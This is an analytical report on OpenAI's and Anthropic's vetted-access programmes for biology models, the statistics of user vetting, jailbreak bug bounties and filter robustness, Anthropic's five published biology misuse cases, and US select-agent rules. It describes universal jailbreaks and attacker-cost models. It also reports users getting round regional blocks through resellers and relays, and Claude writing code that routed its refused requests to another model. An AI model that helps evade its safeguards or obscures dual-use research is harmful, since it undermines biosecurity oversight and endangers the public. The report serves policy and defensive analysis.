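OpenAI has three programmes. The oldest, from 2025, gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. An institution must already have a service agreement and must ask its account representative for an application, so the programme is in effect limited to customers OpenAI already knows.

In April 2026 OpenAI added GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery. At first only business customers in the United States could apply for access. On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. On the unpublished RNA data that Anthropic also used to test Mythos 5, the best of Rosalind's ten attempts beat more than 95 percent of human experts at predicting how well sequences would perform, and about 84 percent at designing new ones.

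The third programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers OpenAI's general-purpose models. Organisations can apply without an OpenAI account. OpenAI directs anyone who needs its most capable biology models to Rosalind instead.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its 2025 scaling policy already allowed it to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if vetting, monitoring and similar controls offered equivalent protection. On 27 August 2026, it announced the first participants in the programme it had developed with the US government, and a few days later it said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. On 5 September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by the life-science consultancy IntuitionLabs, described the Life Sciences Verification Program as an invitation-only trial. Organisations could apply through the programme by the time Mythos 5.2 was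 released in November, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic also checks scientists for two other schemes, which are easy to confuse with this one. It offers free subscriptions to the heads of laboratories at universities and nonprofits, who can add their researchers once Anthropic has verified them. It also gives research credits worth up to $50,000 per project and puts those applications through a biosecurity assessment. Anthropic said when it announced the subscriptions in August that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for now. The venom group could therefore have passed both checks and still got no answer from Mythos.

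### What OpenAI asks for

The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research are public and detailed, so they are the best guide to what an application involves.

The venom group must apply through its university. The applicant has to prove who they are and where they work, and must have the authority to apply on the university's behalf. The research also has to fit the institution's mission. A venom project at a medical school would easily meet this requirement, but the same project at an accounting firm would presumably prompt questions. OpenAI lists the same requirements on a second form, for trusted access in the life sciences.

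If OpenAI approves the application, the university may use the programme only for the work it described. The permitted categories are broad and include vaccine development, public health, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means the checks investors make before putting money into a biotechnology company. But the university must tell OpenAI about any material change to the information it gave. Research often changes direction, so a group that starts by studying blood pressure and ends up studying nerve damage may have to write to OpenAI before it continues.

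The contract also deals with insiders, meaning people who misuse access that they hold legitimately. The university makes declarations about its own controls, which cover:

- a misconduct policy and a way to report colleagues, such as an anonymous hotline
- periodic reviews of who has access
- separation of duties, so that people with special privileges cannot act without someone else's involvement
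- background checks "where appropriate"
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any actual or suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

These are sensible controls, and a large drug company probably has most of them already. But the university itself attests that it has them. OpenAI can ask for supporting documents before approval and throughout the access period, which helps if its staff know what to ask for. They would still struggle to tell from a policy document whether people use the hotline it describes.

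The indemnity is meant to give the university a financial reason to take its obligations seriously. If someone uses its approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the university has to pay. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

An indemnity works for losses that the customer can afford. Suppose the university could pay at most $1 billion, and misuse of its account contributed to an epidemic that cost $10 trillion, the illustrative figure used earlier. The university could cover one ten-thousandth of the damage. The clause should still encourage the university to protect its passwords. But the university would pay the same for a $1 billion accident as for a worldwide catastrophe, so the clause adds no extra incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

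### What approval unlocks, and how it ends

Some safeguards remain after approval. Under the 2025 programme, OpenAI lets its models answer in more detail on dual-use subjects, but it still blocks content associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. The venom group could probably get help with its toxin, but it could not get help with spreading a toxin.

Anthropic's programme most likely keeps safety filters on for verified researchers but sets them to allow more, so a vetted scientist may still run into a refusal. According to an Anthropic guide quoted by IntuitionLabs, Mythos 5.1 runs safety classifiers covering the same categories as Fable 5, and Anthropic has described filters suited to professional research. TrustList describes Mythos 5.2 as Fable without its biology safeguards, but that is probably too simple.

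IntuitionLabs also reported in early September that Anthropic had not published detailed eligibility criteria, and attributed this to the risk that publishing too much about AI and biological threats could itself help an attacker. The concern has some merit, because a person who knows exactly what reviewers look for can prepare a more convincing false application. But honest applicants need to know how to qualify, and OpenAI has published a good deal about its own requirements without obviously revealing anything useful to an attacker. A company could keep its fraud checks secret and still publish who is eligible, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

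OpenAI may suspend or terminate access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Giving false information on the form, or failing to update it, counts as a material breach of the contract. The company can also change the terms by posting a new version after reasonable notice, and customers accept the changes if they keep using the programme. This flexibility makes sense for safety, because OpenAI can cut off a stolen account without waiting for a hearing. But the venom group might lose its main research tool halfway through a three-year project because of a false alarm.

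| Programme | Who can apply | What approval opens | Main published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI special access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Weapons content stays blocked, and OpenAI monitors use |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A separate life-sciences model | Research with a clear public benefit, misuse controls, approved users in secure environments |
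| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verifiable research purpose | General-purpose models for approved biology work | Insider-risk declarations, 24-hour notice, indemnity |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-sciences organisations, by application | Mythos, with looser biology filters than Fable | Safety classifiers still run |

### Can a check on the user reveal the purpose?

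The case for restriction relies on user checks to tell good purposes from bad ones, but none of the checks above observes a purpose directly. The more often people with harmful purposes can show a real identity, a real employer and a plausible project, the weaker these are as evidence of a harmless purpose.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Let h be the share of applicants who intend harm, t the chance that such an applicant passes the check, and r the chance that an honest applicant passes. Among the people who get in, the share who intend harm is

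h × t ÷ (h × t + (1 − h) × r).

If t and r are equal, this equals h, and the check has no benefit. It helps only to the extent that dishonest applicants fail it more often than honest ones.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them intend harm, so h is one in 1,000. Honest applicants pass 90 percent of the time, and so do dishonest applicants with real credentials. Dishonest applicants without real credentials pass 10 percent of the time, because forging an institution is hard. These numbers are invented, and the real share of dishonest applicants could be far lower. In the table, only the number of dishonest applicants with real credentials changes.

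| Dishonest applicants with real credentials | Dishonest applicants admitted | Honest applicants admitted | Share of those admitted who intend harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 10 | 1.0 | 8,991 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 2 of 10 | 2.6 | 8,991 | 1 in 3,500 |
| All 10 | 9.0 | 8,991 | 1 in 1,000 |

The check makes the admitted group nine times safer than the applicants as a whole in the first row, but makes no difference in the last. The middle row is probably the most realistic, and there the two people with real credentials account for about 70 percent of the danger from admitted applicants.

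The check also rejects 999 honest applicants in every row. In the middle row, it rejects about 135 honest people for each dishonest one, so a rejection, like a blocked request, is weak evidence against the person.

Several of the trials described earlier suggest that trained users get more out of a strong model than beginners do. A dishonest applicant whose real doctorate and laboratory get them through vetting is also unusually able to use the answers. Vetting is therefore best at excluding the people who were least likely to succeed anyway. If the anthrax letters came from a government scientist, as the FBI concluded, he would have been this kind of applicant.

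Judging an institution is also hard. Anthropic was alarmed by the chikungunya research partly because of its link to a military research institute. OpenAI works on AI-guided protein design with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and also does a great deal of civilian science. Both judgements may be right, but a link to a weapons institution evidently counts against some scientists and not others. This suggests that companies are partly judging which government the institution serves.

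Thieves can also steal a researcher's account after the check. If each of the roughly 9,000 people admitted had a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing control of their account, thieves would take over about nine accounts a year, as many as the dishonest applicants admitted in the worst row of the table. Most thieves would want something other than virology, but a careful attacker might well find it easier to steal a scientist's password than to pass the check by posing as one. The 24-hour rule limits the damage only once somebody at the institution has noticed the theft.

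In OpenAI's scheme, an organisation can apply on behalf of its proposed users, so OpenAI relies on the institution to know its own people. This can be difficult in shared laboratories, where students arrive and leave, visitors borrow computers, and a professor may forget to remove someone who has left. The listed safeguards include periodic access reviews for this reason.

### What vetting does achieve

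Vetting has some use even though it cannot reveal applicants' intentions, because it deters some people from applying. Someone who plans a serious crime may not want to give a company their real name, their employer and a written account of their interests. In the example, this deterrence would lower h before anyone reviewed an application. The company's records would not show who was deterred, so the size of the effect is unknown.

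The check also reduces the number of users to monitor, which may be its most underrated benefit. A company's staff cannot read millions of conversations, but they can look closely at a few thousand users. They also know what each of those users is supposed to be working on. If the venom group starts asking how to make a respiratory virus spread more easily, a reviewer can see that the question doesn't fit the group's stated project and ask why. Reviewers can't make that comparison for an anonymous member of the public, who has not stated a project.

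A monitoring system could flag users whose requests do not fit their approved project. If it caught half of the dishonest users in the middle row of the table and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest ones, the company would have about 91 people to look into. About one in 70 of them would intend harm, compared with one in 3,500 before the flag. One in 70 is still far too low to justify automatic bans, but it is high enough to justify a phone call, and a small team could call all 91.

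The half that the system misses would include anyone whose cover story closely matches the real plan. A person who wants to make a virus more dangerous can apply to do vaccine research on that virus, and their requests will then fit the stated project. The chikungunya work involved practicing scientists, and even a full investigation did not reveal its aim.

The premise therefore holds, but not strongly enough to make the argument for restriction conclusive. Vetting users probably keeps out most impostors, makes the remaining users easier to monitor and gives investigators a name to start from. It does much less to stop trained insiders and state scientists. Vetting works best against amateurs, so developers that rely on it but now say they worry about well-resourced groups, as Anthropic does, need monitoring at least as much.

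Companies could partly measure how well the checks work by hiring testers to submit applications from invented laboratories, much as security firms send fake phishing emails, and publishing how many passed. That would give an estimate of t for impostors. It would not help with insiders, because nobody can recruit a representative sample of scientists who secretly intend harm.

### Who is left out

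All of these programmes are designed for organisations. Both of OpenAI's public forms ask for an organisational affiliation, and TrustList describes Mythos as a model that organisations apply for. A retired virologist, an independent toxicologist or a member of a community laboratory may have good reasons to want the stronger model but no employer to list. OpenAI's approved uses seem to cover an investor evaluating a biotechnology company, if the investor's firm applies, but an unaffiliated scientist who wants to study the company's drug has no obvious way to get access.

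The companies have a reasonable case for favoring institutions. An institution hires and supervises people, runs safety committees and can discipline someone who misbehaves. When OpenAI accepts a university, it relies on those checks. For each applicant without an institution, OpenAI would have to do that work itself, and the applicant would have no colleagues who could report misconduct.

This explains why independent applicants should face a different check, but it doesn't justify having none. Anthropic's research credits are open to any researcher, and the company assesses each application for biosecurity concerns. Less is at stake because the credits don't give access to restricted biology, but they show that a company can assess a project without relying entirely on the applicant's employer. An established laboratory could also sponsor an outside scientist and accept responsibility for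 their account.

Small laboratories can apply, but the conditions suit large ones better. A start-up with four employees would struggle to separate duties, and the person named to watch for insider threats might be the one most able to misuse the system. The indemnity could deter a small firm from applying but would matter little to a large drug company. The customers OpenAI named at Rosalind's launch included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a large nonprofit. Lighter terms for lower-risk work would be fairer, and parts of the contract already allow for judgement about what is appropriate.

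Access has also depended on where researchers work. Scientists outside the United States waited nearly five months longer than Americans to apply for Rosalind, and Anthropic's programme began with American organisations. A company can more easily verify institutions in a country whose registers, laws and universities it knows, so starting at home is defensible for a short trial. But chikungunya, for example, is mainly a tropical disease, and a public health laboratory in the tropics may have more use for a strong virology model than most American universities. Worldwide availability will not help that laboratory much if reviewers cannot tell whether it is genuine.

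People without fuller access can still use Opus 5 or OpenAI's public models. OpenAI also released a free add-on that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

### Privacy

An applicant has to describe research that may be unpublished, and then carry it out on a system whose owner watches for misuse. A drug company's questions to the system could alone reveal which disease it is working on and which molecules look promising, and a university's could reveal an idea that a rival might publish first.

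Anthropic runs its own drug programme, which funding bodies do not normally do. This weakens the usual reply that scientists already disclose a lot to those who oversee them, such as proposals to funding bodies and protocols to safety committees. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company wants to find treatments for rare diseases and has taken its biology work beyond computer tests. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that robots running on Claude will do some of the work at the new laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area.

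Anthropic told Reuters that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Deutscher took this to mean that it might license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. Even as a licensor, Anthropic could be racing another group to patent the same molecule. None of this suggests that Anthropic has misused anyone's data. It could address most of the worry by barring its own biologists from ever seeing applications or safety logs and having an outside auditor confirm that they don't.

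Safety monitoring conflicts with users' privacy, because a company can only detect a suspicious pattern over several weeks if it keeps records for that long. According to IntuitionLabs, a safeguards programme for large businesses includes a zero-retention option for models such as Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud service, available for internal use until the end of 2026. It is unclear whether vetted biology users can choose this option. If they can, the company would have to catch misuse as it happened, and would lose much of the advantage of knowing its users. Vetted scientists who get looser filters should probably expect less privacy in return, as long as the company tells them how long it keeps their records and who may read them.

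### Is restriction a sales strategy?

Critics of AI companies often suspect that safety announcements double as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous for the public makes it sound worth paying for. Restricting access can also help sales by bringing valuable customers into long contracts and helping the company learn in detail what they need.

OpenAI's programmes lend some support to this suspicion, because a scientist could reasonably find it hard to tell the safety review from the sales process. The 2025 scheme was open only to institutions with service agreements, which had to go through an account representative to get access. Rosalind has its own price list, and OpenAI named the management consultancies McKinsey, BCG and Bain as partners that help customers find uses for it.

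Anthropic's prices suggest that it isn't restricting access mainly to profit from scarcity. Mythos 5.1 cost the same as its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often part of a word). TrustList lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40, also the same as its public counterpart. Anthropic could presumably charge drug companies much more. It also turns away biologists who would happily pay, and IntuitionLabs notes that an organisation cannot pay to bypass the vetting.

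A company can benefit from restricting a model even when prices are equal. If Anthropic's own drug researchers can use Mythos freely while most outside scientists are limited to Opus, the company gets a head start in a field it plans to work in, whatever its reason for the restriction. Nobody has shown that the head start is the reason, and the timing fits the safety explanation at least as well, since Anthropic applied broad filters when its assessment of the model's abilities changed.

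A commercial motive would not make the restriction wrong, since any danger from the model's help exists whether or not someone earns money by controlling it. But the motive is a reason to look harder at choices that safety does not explain. Requiring secure accounts and a named supervisor makes sense for safety. Requiring an existing sales contract is harder to defend, although it gives the company a known customer that it can hold to legal terms. OpenAI's newer biology form dropped that requirement, which is some evidence that the company did not need it for safety.

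The companies could better answer the charge that they favor large paying customers by publishing how many universities, nonprofits, small firms and large corporations apply, and how many of each they accept. The charge would look justified if large paying customers got through quickly while equally careful university laboratories waited for months.

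## Attempts to get round the restrictions

People who fail the vetting, or never apply, can still try to get restricted answers out of the public model, and developers expect them to. After a company adds a new filter, people look for a jailbreak, and sooner or later someone finds one and either reports it or uses it. The company then fixes the filter, and people start looking for another jailbreak.

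Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Anthropic assumes that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one answer would leave most of the project undone. Anthropic says that when it first wrote its ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. Since 2025, the question has been how much harder developers have made it to find and use them.

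### Paying people to break the filter

Companies pay researchers rewards, known as bug bounties, for reporting jailbreaks that the companies might otherwise discover only in an attacker's conversations. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter trained to block questions about chemical weapons. To win, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

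Anthropic estimated that each of the four had spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Averaged over the eight questions, the answers they got earned about 70 percent of the points for detail that the same model earned with no filter. That probably overstates the filter's effect, because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

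In an earlier study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and none of them found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. Participants in the later public challenge did find one. The two filters may have differed, but the later jailbreak is a reason for caution whenever a company reports that testers found nothing.

Anthropic says it can often repair a weakness in one to ten days by adjusting the filter, while a more basic flaw may take weeks or months. In one experiment, it retrained a filter on variations of attacks it had already seen, and the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new filter also blocked 21.5 percent of a set of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9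 percent. Anthropic thinks more training on harmless biology would fix this. If it doesn't, each repair will block slightly more of the legitimate questions biologists ask.

Both companies now run bounties continuously. Anthropic's 2025 rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and the company calculated that the top prize paid a skilled tester about $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers filters already in use and accepts reports of jailbreaks that people have seen in public.

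OpenAI first ran a separate jailbreak contest for each model. Entrants to the *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) and the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) cut the questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

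OpenAI may have doubled its reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, because it wanted more skilled applicants, or because it feared that someone else would pay more. Anthropic watches black markets because of this last risk, and has said it might raise its own rewards if jailbreaks turned out to be worth more than it pays. OpenAI's participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public will learn how often they succeed only if OpenAI publishes the figure.

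### Is defence gaining?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) provides the most useful outside measurement of how hard safeguards are to bypass. The institute's experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, trying to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

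The 40-fold difference is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only two models, which the institute does not name. Some of it may reflect differences between companies, since the institute also found that some very recent models still fall to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others resist for many hours. Greater capability alone does not make models safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science exam explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the rest mainly to how much work the developer had done on the model's defences.

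It has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The answers obtained with those jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards, which is less reassuring than Anthropic's 70 percent.

The filters now take less computing power to run. Anthropic reports that its first generation increased computing needs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent. The later design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05 percent of everyday traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing power of the version it was compared with. These figures are for the narrow weapons filters, and the broad biology filter on Fable blocks far more. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and no attack got all eight target answers in the detail an undefended model would give.

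How reassuring is a result of zero? Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. The highest rate that fits the result reasonably well is therefore

r ≈ 3 ÷ 1,700,

or about one jailbreak for every 570 hours of work. That is a great deal for a hobbyist. Ten full-time experts would get through it in about a week and a half.

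AI companies' filters vary widely in how well they resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the same set of automated attacks on four models in July 2026. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

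The dollar figures apply to a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and says that surviving its tests does not certify a model as secure. According to SC Media, some 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's own bounty for Fable 5, but those attempts were about hacking, so the results are weak evidence about biology.

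Hours of expert work may also become a worse measure of a filter's strength. The UK AI Security Institute has announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such software, an attacker may need only computing time to get past a filter that once took 50 hours of labour, although developers can use the same software to find weaknesses first.

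People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that, soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have broken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since complained that there is no agreed scale of severity. It began work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the cybersecurity bypass that led to the US order of June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would also help in biology, because simply counting jailbreaks gives a vague answer to one question the same weight as a month of expert advice.

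On balance, the best-defended models have become much harder to break since 2024, at least on the subjects their developers chose to defend. This improvement does not extend to every company, and nobody has shown that any model can withstand a determined team.

### Why a rising cost stops a novice first

An attacker who needs help for two months has to keep getting past the filter while the developer keeps repairing it. Let c be the hours of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, d the days it lasts before a patch, and T the days over which the attacker needs answers. If T is longer than d and each patch sends the attacker back to the beginning, the total work is

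c × T ÷ d.

The table starts from Anthropic's average of 50 hours. The other numbers are invented, and the last two columns assume a 40-hour week.

| Situation | c (hours) | d (days) | T (days) | Total hours | One expert | Ten experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 5 | 60 | 600 | 15 weeks | A week and a half |
| Slower patches | 50 | 30 | 60 | 100 | Two and a half weeks | Just over a day |
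| Stronger filter | 500 | 5 | 60 | 6,000 | Nearly three years | 15 weeks |
| Less help needed | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 | Just over a week | Less than a day |

A filter ten times as strong would probably make a lone expert give up, but a government could get its answers within months by assigning ten people to the problem, or within weeks by assigning fifty. Even the $14,000 in FAR.AI's estimate is a small sum for an organised group, and Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions on its weapons.

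Most novices could not do what any row of the table describes, because the hours listed are for an expert. Anthropic credits 339 people with getting past the first question of its challenge, and only four of them finished. A novice would more likely wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. On that estimate, someone who depended on them would be shut out at least 80 percent of the time, and might not know on which days one would work.

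The state in the last row has another advantage, which is that its scientists already know most of what they need and may want only a few good answers rather than two months of teaching. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

Patching a filter quickly matters as much as making it strong. In the second row, slower repairs cut the attacker's work by five sixths, although the filter is just as good. The developer can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody may be able to use it for a long time. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because many bounty hunters are searching at once, and one of them would probably find the same weakness. A government that wanted to keep a jailbreak secret would be relying on none of them finding it.

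In the real cases that Anthropic has described, scientists found easier ways to get help than breaking the filter, which the discussion above assumes an attacker has to do.

### The five biology cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no private firm had released such evidence about its own customers before. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

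| Subject | What the filter did | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Kept the work on older, weaker models | Mostly clerical help with planning and data |
| Poxviruses and immunity | Let the work through | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | Mostly let the work through | Help with a catalogue and design software |
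| Redesigned toxins | Mostly let the work through | Help with design and progress reports |

The filter blocked the chikungunya request in May, and Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the proposal's link to a military research institute. The request had come through a commercial platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions, in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid its users' locations and relied on a service that kept no record of their conversations.

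The developers of one service that used Claude knew that its refusals annoyed their customers, and they built their own fallback that sent refused requests to another company's model. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version, after the developers presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic has not said which rival model received the requests or whether it answered them.

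Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and told the affected companies and governments. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform again under new identities, while its customers kept reaching Claude through other firms' services. The chikungunya project also continued. Claude helped edit project documents that described the altered viruses mainly by the abilities they had lost, although the original proposal had been about making the virus more harmful.

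The bird flu researcher, who worked at a credible institution and had evaded Anthropic's regional block, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The research concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and why it causes such severe disease. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early if it arises naturally, but could also help someone create one. The plan was at a very early stage, but the data suggested that the researcher's group had real virus samples.

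Anthropic counts this case as a partial success because its filters pushed the researcher onto Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could not do expert-level biology. The researcher still got help, but it was of lower quality. Anthropic's official fallback has the same effect, except that here the company had not chosen the user or the subject.

In the third case, an account that appeared to belong to one person belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The proposal concerned genes that help poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics in about an hour. The filter did not block the work because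 its stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

If the customer had used Fable instead, the fallback would most likely have sent the work to Opus 5 anyway, so the restriction on Fable would have made little difference for a task like this one.

The last two cases involved substances that do not spread from person to person. In one, a researcher built a catalogue of venom components from several kinds of animal, along with software to optimise them. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components cause paralysis. This case is a real counterpart to the hypothetical venom group in the previous section. The researcher had state support and was based in a country that Anthropic does not serve.

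The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme, again describing the work mostly in medical terms. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its rules on location, so it did not have to decide what the research was for.

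Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many. The five cases are not evidence of how common worrying work is, because Anthropic chose them for being unusual.

None of the five biology cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. But four of them came to light in May, before Fable 5 was released, so the absence of these models is only limited evidence that the newer safeguards work.

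### Weapons research or ordinary science?

Two outside specialists who read Anthropic's findings before publication found them alarming. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw in them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

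Both went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but was concerned by gain-of-function work (altering an organism to give it new or stronger abilities) at a military institution.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was not persuaded even of that. He told Gounder that the pathogens all occur naturally somewhere and threaten public health now, so "studying them is not suspicious on its own". The American military also studies infectious diseases, to protect its troops. Before linking a project to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's connections and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic withheld most of the information an outsider would need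 to make that judgement.

Koblentz says that secrecy like these scientists' can be a sign of a weapons program, but that scientists also want the best tools for their careers. Another specialist, whom Gounder does not name, found the cases consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help that Americans and Europeans get.

This second explanation is plausible. In a country where Anthropic sells nothing, an honest vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist both have to get round the block to use Claude, so evading it is almost no evidence of which one a user is. The deliberately vague progress reports are more suspicious because an honest researcher had less need to write them that way, though scientists do sometimes hide unpublished work from rivals.

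Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but added, "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary." He said no US policy requires anyone to assess frontier models or biological AI models for such risks.

Inglesby and Koblentz can both be right. Koblentz asks what the scientists were doing, which cannot be determined from the public evidence. Inglesby's complaint would stand even if all five projects were innocent, because a company less interested in looking might have found nothing and told nobody. Weber's reading conflicts with Koblentz's, and Koblentz's fits what Anthropic has published better. Treating the five groups as known weapons developers would be a mistake, though a company does not need proof of weapons development to decide whom to serve.

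### Reading the request and checking the user

The third premise of the argument for restriction was that a filter cannot distinguish a good purpose from a bad one from the text of a request. The venom and toxin cases support this premise less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge purpose, so it let the researchers' work through as intended.

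The better evidence comes from Anthropic's investigators, who could not establish intent even though they could look at whole projects, the accounts behind them and the institutions involved. A filter has much less information, so the premise looks sound for professional research.

The cases give less support to the fourth premise, that checking the user can reveal the purpose. Details about the users, namely a military institute, state funding and a blocked location, made ordinary-looking biology worth investigating, but they only raised suspicion. Most of these people would presumably have passed a check of their qualifications and employment, and only a check of their country would have stopped them.

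Even an honest applicant might be wrong about the purpose of their work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director and later defected, described colleagues who learned the real aim only after promotion. If a company had interviewed the junior staff, they could have sincerely described a peaceful purpose.

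Anthropic concludes that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The five cases only partly support this. They show that a company relying on filters alone has to guess about its users, but none involved a vetted user, so they cannot show that vetting would have worked. A company would also have to keep checking who is using an account after approving it, because a single account can hide more than a dozen people. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no records, and a trusted-access programme that let its members use such a service would lose much of the benefit of knowing their names.

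## Government approval of models and users

Governments have decades of experience deciding which scientists to trust, but AI companies are new to it. Government rules mostly cover physical materials, such as pathogens and chemicals. American officials tried to restrict written knowledge in a similar way during a dispute over two flu papers, but gave up within months.

### Germs, chemicals and two papers

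An American laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program to keep Ebola virus. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the program. "Select agents" are the several dozen germs and toxins that the departments consider severe threats to people, animals or crops. Congress ordered controls on shipping them in 1996, after a man with links to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by mail order. It extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

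Everyone who will handle the agents needs government approval. The FBI searches its databases for facts that disqualify a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, a dishonourable discharge or suspected involvement in terrorism. Citizens of the few countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism cannot get access unless they are permanent residents. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess their staff's suitability themselves and keep monitoring them. The government added that duty after the FBI concluded that a scientist with authorised access had sent the anthrax letters.

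The FBI can find information that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily see. Applicants can also read the rules in advance and ask for a review if they are refused. But the search covers a person's past, so someone with a clean record and a hidden purpose will pass it, as they would pass a company's vetting. The programme is also small, with about 230 registered institutions. They keep materials that an inspector can count and lock up, and the rules barely cover what their staff may read or ask.

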